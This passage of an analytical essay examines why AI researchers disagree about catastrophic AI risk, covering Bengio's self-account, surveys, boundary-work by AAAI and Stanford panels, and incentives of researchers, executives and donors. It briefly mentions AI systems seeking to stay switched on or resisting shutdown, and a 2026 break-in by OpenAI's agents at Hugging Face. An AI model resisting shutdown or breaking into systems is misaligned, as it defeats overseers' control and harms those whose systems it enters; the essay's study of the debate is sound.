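The need for publications cannot explain why an established professor with a Turing Award would neglect the risk. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explained his own neglect by saying that he had worked in the field since 1986 and had built his career and identity around the idea that he was doing good for humanity and science.

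Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good path. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He wrote that people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think that their work could be greatly destructive, so they push the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

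This is motivated reasoning that protects the researcher's self-respect rather than their money. It could affect academics as much as company staff, which might help explain why the two groups give such similar estimates of the risk.

The reassuring arguments that Bengio accepted were respectable. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, society would enjoy large benefits long before then, and nobody could design safety measures for systems whose design was still unknown. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He came to expect, with 90% confidence, human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, and signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

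Bengio had at least as much invested in his work in 2023 as in 2019, so a change in his stake does not explain why he changed his mind. The evidence had changed, and he says this is what persuaded him. An unbiased researcher who had set the risk aside because human-level AI seemed far away would also have started to worry when it seemed close. Attachment to his work may have delayed Bengio's change of mind by several years or not at all.

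One detail in Bengio's essay suggests that attachment to his own work somewhat delayed his concern about AI risk. He mentions that his papers were among those arguing that systems like ChatGPT lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning. His research was more valuable if that was true and building larger models would not be enough. He therefore had a professional reason, apart from any wish to feel virtuous, to think that human-level AI was a long way off.

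Bengio was also describing his earlier self after changing sides. People who change their minds have to explain why they were wrong before, and may blame bias for an honest mistake. A researcher who had stopped worrying might find just as much bias in the earlier worry. Krueger's memories offer a partial check on Bengio's account. He recalls that Bengio moved fairly quickly from treating the worry as nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should study, while more pressing problems came first. This matches Bengio's memory of giving the risk low priority rather than denying it. However, Bengio thanks Krueger in the essay, so the two accounts may not be independent.

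Krueger suspects that attachment affected Hinton and LeCun too. Deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks, began to triumph in 2012 after years as an underdog. Its leaders would have spoiled the moment by asking whether its success was a bad thing. This is plausible, but people who are proud of deep learning also have a reason to expect it to achieve a lot, and people who expect that tend to worry more. When a listener at Gates's talk suggested that researchers have big incentives to be optimistic about what AI can do, Gates replied that a surprising number of them had thought human-level AI would never arrive.

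### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Researchers may be unworried because they don't know the arguments for AI risk. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people.

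Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were less likely to hold reassuring views. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. For example, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical tool unrelated to catastrophic risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, and explains about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of this correlation could come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom were from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They made up only 9% of the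 sample, but they were much more worried than everyone else and knew the terms from their jobs.

If unfamiliarity causes dismissal, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. With 87 people divided among four texts, Field could have detected only a large effect, and a few minutes of reading teaches people little. Gates's interviewees reported more change after a much longer conversation, but Gates had no comparison group and relied on self-reports.

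Worry may also lead researchers to read about AI risk. A researcher who becomes alarmed has a reason to learn what instrumental convergence means, while one who thinks the subject is silly does not. This is mostly what happened to Bengio, who read more about AI safety only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had worried him. In Gates's interviews, people who had already heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely than others to accept the argument for it. Yampolskiy's hope that education will end denial therefore looks too optimistic.

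Unfamiliarity with AI risk is an alternative to the incentive explanation only if incentives did not cause it. A student who avoids a topic because it is hard to publish will know little about it ten years later. If most researchers' unfamiliarity arose this way, familiarity should have risen as safety papers became easier to publish, and it seems to have. In early 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, 70% of academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, which is a stricter test. But the samples differ, and researchers could have learned about alignment from newspapers after ChatGPT rather than because safety papers became easier to publish.

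Knowing more did not make most of these researchers think catastrophe was urgent. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstate them. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey similarly expressed concern but gave the risks low priority. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain the opinions of someone like LeCun, who has argued about these risks in public for years and still rejects them.

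## Defending the field's reputation and its borders

A researcher can know the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe well and still refuse to treat them as part of the science. Prominent AI researchers have called the idea science fiction, compared it to religion, and questioned whether the people who spread it understand AI. Everyone in the field benefits from its good reputation, so the wish to defend it could influence even researchers who have no shares, no company grant and no need for another paper. Researchers who dismiss the idea may also be right that it doesn't belong in the science.

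### Gieryn's three cases

Sociologists call this kind of line-drawing boundary-work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists describe science to the public and what they gain by it. Philosophers had long asked a different question, which was what all sciences have that nothing else does, such as theories that an experiment could refute. Gieryn studied three cases, and the scientists in each had a different goal.

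John Tyndall was a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London, at a time when scientists had little money and few jobs. The Church controlled much of education, and many Britons credited engineers rather than scientists with industrial progress. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. He wanted to expand scientists' authority into areas that other professions held. By 1914, two decades after his death, public spending on civil science had reached £2 million.

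In early 19th-century Edinburgh, anatomists wanted to expel their rival George Combe from science. Combe practised phrenology, the supposed reading of people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, and much of the public accepted him as a scientist until about 1820. The anatomists objected that his theories were too vague to test, that he appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts, and that he had religious and political aims. The university refused him a professorship, the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let him form a phrenology section, and the anatomists kept their authority over the study of the brain.

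Gieryn's last case is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet military. The panel replied that universities produced basic knowledge, and that the Soviets got most of their useful technology through purchases and espionage. When discussing funding, however, it stressed how much American technology owed to basic research. The panel sought to protect scientists' autonomy by blaming people outside science for the harm.

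Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose whichever true description suited the occasion. Boundary-work therefore doesn't require anyone to lie, as Yampolskiy's oil executives do. But this also makes the motive hard to prove. Gieryn infers it largely from what the scientists stood to gain, and anatomists who cared only about evidence would also have rejected phrenology.

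### The 2009 panel on "radical views"

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI while he was the society's president. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who all later took part in disputes about AI risk. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) quoted Horvitz as saying that the field would have to make a statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and public concern about intelligent machines. He also said technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

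In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), attributed both hopes of utopia and fears of catastrophe to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. The subgroup that studied these "radical" outcomes wanted scientists to explain why they were comfortable and to direct attention to shorter-term problems. This looks like boundary-work similar to Tyndall's. Novelists and futurists had been telling the public where intelligent machines would lead, and the panel claimed the subject for AI scientists. The chairs did not explain in the report why the panel thought the radical outcomes unlikely.

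The idea came partly from inside the field. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, also warned about the risks. The panel also had a dissenter, David McAllester, who thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, according to the Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Yet Bart Selman, the co-chair, later recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel found them too alarmist.

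Concern for the field's reputation does not explain everything the panel did. The panel called for research on predicting and checking the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. Horvitz told The New York Times that scientists might do some research in a high-security laboratory, which he would be unlikely to suggest if he only wanted to calm the public. The panel was also as skeptical of utopia as of catastrophe. Its members had good reason to doubt both, since researchers in 2009 openly described progress in AI as disappointing.

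In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides about the panel and what followed, Selman reports that a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within five years, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

### The Stanford report and "tribalism"

Horvitz later designed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project that convenes a panel to assess AI about every five years. Five of the 17 members of its first panel had served on the 2009 panel. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It warned that a society that approached AI mainly with fear would make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, which would impede work on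 safety. The 1982 panel had similarly argued that controls on research would damage the security they were supposed to protect.

The sentence about robots astonished Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers saying publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel offered no argument for the claim, and Russell suspected that its main cause was "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on AI. He thought this was a strange way to defend a field, because it meant saying the field would never achieve its goal.

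Russell may have read too much into one sentence. The panel was contrasting AI with films, and a "race of superhuman robots" could mean something narrower than any machine more capable than people. Its task was to describe life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and a chapter on self-driving cars or hospitals can be written without a theory of superintelligence. Grosz and Stone, who had led the project's standing committee and its panel, explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

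Applying that policy meant deciding which views were excessive. Grosz and Stone included the idea of "general purpose AI", meaning a capability that could make any device more intelligent, and wrote that it "remains science fiction". The label did not last long. In February 2026 more than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and had advisers nominated by 29 countries.

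### Etzioni's poll

If tribalism produced the sentence about robots, AI researchers should have been less dismissive when they answered anonymously. A poll from the same year allows a rough check. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on both the 2009 and the Stanford panels, had the AAAI send one question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions. The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, of whom none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

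Three-quarters of these fellows therefore expected superintelligence eventually. Etzioni published the results in September 2016, the same month the Stanford panel called superhuman robots probably impossible. The fellows were answering a different question, and most of those invited did not reply. Still, if the panel meant what Russell took it to mean, it was presenting a minority opinion as the field's view.

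Etzioni presented the poll in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, and his article's subtitle appealed to "the people who should really know". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers had asked about harm, and more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

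Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, because a person can expect something in 40 years and worry about it now, as many people do about climate change. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow in his article who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said his main point was that scientists should assess claims about risk with data. Few would disagree with that, but his data could not answer the question in his headline.

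His appeal to the people who should know treated AI researchers as authorities on the whole question, but their expertise covers only part of it. They are better placed than a philosopher to judge how soon a machine could outperform people, but not to judge whether Bostrom's conclusion follows from his premises.

### Lines within AI

Gieryn noted that scientists also draw such lines between specialties and schools within a science. Russell was an AI researcher who had co-written the field's best-known textbook, but he had made his name with work on probability and rational decision-making before neural networks became dominant. Deep learning researchers could therefore discount him as a figure from an older kind of AI, and his warnings as being about machines that nobody was building any more.

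Deep learning researchers had themselves been treated as outsiders in a similar way. Selman recalls that many AI researchers had moved away from neural networks before the approach succeeded. The objection to Russell also became much weaker in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio began giving similar warnings. LeCun belongs to the same school as Hinton and Bengio but was not persuaded, so loyalty to that school cannot explain his view.

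### Ng on frightened students

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and now runs an investment fund for AI startups, thought talk of extinction was harming the field. He made this case in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter, The Batch, in October 2023. Some high school students had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and they did not want to be part of that. Ng asked whether such fears were scaring young people away from good careers. He also feared that legislators would require licences for large models, which would hold back open-source developers, and he suspected that some people were raising the alarm for money.

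Here Ng, a leading researcher, stated openly that alarm threatens the field's recruitment and its freedom from regulation. He disclosed that he had a stake in the matter, because the students were taking courses designed by a company in his fund's portfolio. He gave no numbers. Fear may also attract students. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that applications to a leading training programme for safety researchers rose about 20-fold in three years.

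The students' reluctance was a harm only if they were wrong about the risk. If AI might well cause human extinction, a teenager who declines to help build it is behaving responsibly. Ng's complaint about recruitment assumes that the catastrophic-risk claim is false, so it can't be a reason to reject that claim.

### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, had a more technical objection. AI Impacts invited him to take its 2023 survey of AI researchers, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding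 for research that would assess each risk properly.

Another researcher, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity.

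Dietterich liked some of the questions and asked for more research on the risks, so he was not trying to keep the subject out of science. His doubts about how carefully respondents answered also apply to those who said the risk was zero. But refusals like his make the survey less representative, which gives critics another reason to distrust it. Grace and colleagues had to decide who counted as an AI researcher, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that they had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

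### Safety researchers draw lines too

Yampolskiy includes "Wrong Experts" among his types of AI risk skeptic. He writes that most AI experts are not safety researchers, and that a specialist in computer vision is no more an authority on AI safety than an expert on cement is on where to put emergency exits. He has a point, since most respondents in Field's survey knew little or nothing about some basic ideas of AI safety. But the comparison understates what AI researchers know. Whether a machine will become dangerous depends partly on what its design allows it to do, and the people who design such machines know more about that than most people do.

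Yampolskiy also describes AI experts differently depending on what he is arguing. To show broad agreement about AI risk, he cites the open letters that thousands of "leading practitioners" signed. When such practitioners are skeptical, he objects that they work in the wrong specialty. Tyndall changed his description of science in a similar way, and Yampolskiy may be just as sincere. But if only safety researchers count as experts on AI risk, their agreement that the risk is serious is weak evidence, because few people would choose that career if they thought otherwise.

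He also lists what skeptics have called people like him, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "alchemists". The Edinburgh anatomists made the first two charges against Combe. Field notes that the online debate has turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

Even the scope of the safety field is unclear. On a simple definition, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. Someone who works on discrimination by hiring software would qualify under the definition, but might not feel welcome at a safety workshop.

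In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety field formed. They trace its epistemic culture, meaning its habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe, to the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, which brought several communities together. The ideas then spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In announcing a talk on the research, Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, described the communities' culture as one that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

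A newcomer who gets career advice, friends and prize money from one community has reasons other than the arguments to adopt its views. The same is true of a doctoral student in mainstream machine learning. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe only the safety community in depth, so their study can't show that its culture distorts judgement more than the culture of the researchers who dismiss it.

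Transformer, whose main funder also supports much of the safety field, describes how the separation between that field and academia sustains itself. Until recently, most academics considered work on aligning AI "very fringe", according to Krueger. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, likened their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Many safety researchers began publishing on their own websites, partly because academic review was too slow for people who expected human-level AI within a few years. Researchers can join one of these sites, the AI Alignment Forum, only by earning the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Some safety researchers told Krueger that they didn't submit papers to machine learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The unreviewed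 claims on these sites gave academics who saw them another reason to ignore the field.

### Why a science excludes claims it cannot test

The Edinburgh anatomists had an interest in expelling Combe, but they were also right about phrenology. Combe believed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. A field that accepts this kind of answer cannot discover its mistakes. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn finds no stable criteria that always separate science from everything else. But reviewers don't need a general definition of science to ask what evidence would count against a particular claim.

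Ng asked people who were worried about AI how it could cause extinction. He found their arguments vague and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove AI wouldn't cause extinction, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

Researchers can test parts of the catastrophic-risk claim, but not the claim as a whole. For example, they can test whether AI systems resist shutdown, as instrumental convergence predicts. If very capable systems reliably didn't resist, that would count against the idea. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether the probability of extinction is 5% or 0.5%. A strict reviewer could therefore accept research on shutdown while rejecting a paper that offers only a probability.

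The same reviewer should reject untested reassurances. Russell collected examples he had read or heard at conferences, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The reviewer should also reject the Stanford panel's sentence about robots, because the panel gave no evidence for it.

### Two kinds of caution

Scientists who agree about the evidence may still disagree about which mistake to avoid. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, both at Columbia University, did not know whether uranium could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which would make an atomic bomb conceivable. Fermi called the possibility remote. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said about 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if you may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative,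 but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

Fermi and Szilard did not need different incentives to disagree. Fermi was wary of asserting something that might prove false, while Szilard worried about being unprepared if it proved true. An AI researcher who refuses to discuss extinction without better evidence may simply be cautious in the way Fermi was.

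Szilard looks right in this story because the chain reaction worked. Dafoe and Russell give a similar example, in which Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Szilard thought of the chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Such cases show that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often they are, because people remember the alarms that turned out to be justified and forget most of the others.

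The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends Szilard's kind of caution as a general rule. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with chest pain to miss very few heart attacks. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. Even if the median estimate of 5% in the AI Impacts survey were 10,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed that bound.

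Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". He argues that those who want to set the risk aside have a heavier burden of proof than those who want to examine it, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm. His argument is persuasive as a reason to examine the risk, but it doesn't make catastrophe any more likely. Fermi could have accepted the rule without changing his estimate.

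The rule also needs some way to exclude Ng's aliens, who would be just as disastrous. Price answers that we should listen to experts, and he notes that many of AI's leading scientists are worried. But the rule then depends on who counts as an expert, which Etzioni and Yampolskiy were each trying to settle in their own favour. Price has an interest in the answer too, as a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

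### Telling standards from status

Researchers who want to protect the field's standards and those who want to protect its status will both reject a vague prediction of doom. They should react differently to a vague prediction of benefits, which falls short of those standards but improves the field's reputation. The evidence is mixed. The 2009 panel was skeptical about utopia, and the Stanford panel set aside both optimistic and pessimistic extremes. But the Stanford panel also predicted that self-driving cars would soon be commonplace and that AI could "profoundly transform society for the better", while it ruled out superhuman robots without argument.

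If the field keeps claims out because of its standards, it should also accept them once the evidence improves. The 2025 report of the AAAI's next presidential panel on the future of the field had one chapter on AI ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). By then, however, the subject also had the support of Turing Award winners and governments, so a panel concerned about status would have included it too. The earlier change that Selman describes is better evidence that standards were the reason, because it came before most of that support, though he is only one observer.

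An experiment could separate the two motives more cleanly. Researchers would write versions of a short paper that differ only in whether the results suggest that an AI system is dangerous or safe, and send each version to randomly chosen machine learning reviewers. Reviewers who care only about standards should score the versions equally, while those protecting the field's reputation should find more faults in the alarming ones. Safety researchers could review the same papers, to see whether they are harder on the reassuring ones.

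## The same explanations applied to researchers who are worried

Andrew Ng suspected in 2023 that some people were raising the alarm about AI for money. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he explained how that might work. He asked why people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, which he considers closer to science fiction than to science, and listed five incentives:

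- Companies that train large models have pressed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including developers who release models for anyone to download.
- Entrepreneurs can attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".
- Alarm is a cheap way to get attention.
- It lets people play the savior, for example by promising that their AI, unlike a competitor's, will be safe.
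- Someone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI can then sell companies help with following the rules.

Ng pointed to a particular case only for the last of these. It was a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He called the conflict "undisclosed" in the version that The Batch (2024) emailed to subscribers, but the website version doesn't include that word.

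Ng also said he had seen people make moderate remarks about the dangers of AI, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist. He thought that after a few such steps, they felt obliged to stay consistent with what they had already said. This can happen without anyone lying, and the debating experiment by Schwardmann and colleagues gives the explanation some support. Ng added that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", and that he preferred to argue about policies on their merits.

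### The accusation from outside and inside the field

The investor Marc Andreessen had published a more hostile version in June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z, which invests in AI companies. He borrowed an idea economists draw from Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen thought that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering AI panic was probably a bootlegger, and wrote that safety experts "are paid to be doomers". He conceded that impugning people's motives isn't enough, but he questioned them anyway because he considered the worried position extreme and untestable.

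Thomas Dietterich is one of the few participants in this dispute to have described his own side's incentive as plainly as his opponents'. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that organisations such as the Center for AI Safety get their funding by convincing donors that the risk is real, though he did not doubt their sincerity. He said researchers like him get funding by convincing governments and companies that better AI software will bring benefits.

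Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, made a related charge from inside the community in 2019. She argued that money and status were pushing people to forecast human-level AI sooner than was realistic, because project leaders who want large sums have to promise results that justify them. Her example was the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union after its founder wrongly predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. She compared warnings that a rival would build advanced AI first with false claims of a Soviet lead in nuclear weapons, which the US Air Force used to justify building more. She also described an AI organisation that expected human-level AI within 20 years, partly for reasons it said it had to keep secret, which meant outsiders could not check the forecast.

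Taylor did not think most of these people were lying. She blamed motivated reasoning, and she did not rule out that the short forecasts were correct. Critics replied that many of the people who made these forecasts worked at nonprofits or universities, so business optimism was a poor explanation for their views. The forecasts also look less extreme than they did in 2019, because AI researchers in general have since moved their own forecasts earlier, as the AI Impacts surveys show.

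Ng returned to the subject in March 2026 in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, where he accused an "anti-AI coalition" of surveying the public to find messages that would turn people against AI. He cited a British group's study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and about the environment did better. He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction. When he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the person's position is consistent or whether they are promoting whatever will sway the public at that moment.

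Safety researchers do fairly well on that test. Many of them have warned about extinction for more than a decade, and they continue even though Ng's evidence suggests that these warnings persuade few members of the public. But they also need to persuade donors, who may find the warnings more compelling than the public does.

### Executives who warn about their own products

Most of Ng's list concerns people who run companies or want to start one. The simplest charge against them is that "doomsaying is great marketing," as the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023, though he thought that most people who signed that year's statement on extinction were genuinely concerned. He also suggested that executives benefit because talking about a distant catastrophe costs a company much less than dealing with errors, bias and lost jobs now.

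Ng's May 2026 letter, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, describes the commercial gain more exactly. Business software often costs $100 to $1,000 per user a year. If an AI company can persuade a customer that its product replaces an employee who earns $100,000, or makes that employee much more productive, a price of $10,000 starts to look reasonable.

This gives companies a good reason to exaggerate the effect of AI on jobs, but it doesn't easily explain warnings about extinction. Customers will pay more for software that can do an accountant's work, but being told that it might kill everyone won't make them pay more. An investor who took the warning literally would expect governments to shut the company down. The warning is good marketing only if the audience concludes that the technology is powerful and ignores the danger.

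Many investors may be willing to back a company whose chief executive warns about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. Anthropic still entered the stock market in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). His warnings evidently did not frighten investors away, though this doesn't show that they attracted any.

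Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain, is a more plausible gain. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were hyping fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. Whether a law would do this depends on its details. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that needed a very large amount of computing or cost $100 million to train, so most newcomers would have been exempt. But it also required developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency, which The Batch pointed out is a problem when anyone can copy and modify the model. The bill would therefore have been harder on Meta, which gave its models away, than on companies that kept theirs private.

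Companies' commercial interests also roughly match whether they warn about AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to private models and compete with free ones. Meta, whose chief AI scientist ridiculed the idea of extinction, was the best-known supplier of free models. Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry and would lose from almost any slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Fortune).

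Executives have to weigh these gains against the harm that restrictions could do to their companies. Sam Altman used to argue that regulation would hinder AI companies, which suggests that he took this harm seriously. If warnings were reliably profitable, more executives should have copied them, but *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most leaders of large technology companies play the risk down. Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators for all the leading companies, including his own.

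The risk an executive takes by calling for restraint depends on politics, however. When Amodei and Altman were asking for restraint in September 2026, President Trump had just rejected calls for more AI regulation. An executive who asks for a slowdown that Washington has already refused gets credit for responsibility at little risk. A slowdown that bound every company would also keep the leading companies ahead. Executives' warnings are therefore weak evidence about their beliefs in either direction, unless they accept a disadvantage that their competitors avoid.

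### Pay, shares and a few donors

Researchers have different incentives from the executives. A safety researcher at an AI company owns shares that a ban on advanced AI could make nearly worthless. It is convenient for this person to believe that the danger is serious enough to need a safety team but manageable enough for the company to carry on. Many of Anthropic's employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares, and Pollard reports that they cannot sell or give away most of those shares until spring 2027. That gives them a large incentive to stay on good terms with the company and no incentive to say that it should close.

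Safety researchers at nonprofits and universities usually have no such shares. They would have to find other work if everyone stopped worrying, so Andreessen is right that their income depends on the worry. But people who can study the inside of a language model can often help build one, and companies pay much more for that. Fear of losing a particular kind of work, and the colleagues who come with it, therefore explains their beliefs better than fear of unemployment does.

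Their dependence on donors is easier to establish. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The online wiki page *Longtermist Funders* roughly estimates Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at about $65 million a year, or 55% of the total. A single grant can support an entire organisation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

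Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, reports that the fund has typically given $30 million to $40 million a year across about 100 grants. In 2025, 86% of its funding went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. New funds don't necessarily bring new donors, and one that started in 2026 took its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and an existing safety fund. Adding up the funders' budgets can therefore count the same dollars twice, as the *Bulletin* acknowledges.

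Tallinn also publishes his funding priorities, which include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. An applicant who concluded that AI needed none of these would have little to propose. Applicants to his fund don't have to guess what the funder would like to hear, as professors in mainstream machine learning do with a company or an anonymous reviewer. The published list is better evidence of an incentive than anyone has found for grants in the rest of the field. But it is equally consistent with selection, since a worried donor will look for researchers who already agree.

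Having one dominant donor can also discourage researchers from expressing alarm. Some people in the safety community complain that Coefficient Giving avoids applicants who might embarrass it with strange or controversial statements. If they are right, researchers who want its money benefit from sounding concerned and reasonable, and those who think extinction is nearly certain have a reason to understate their view.

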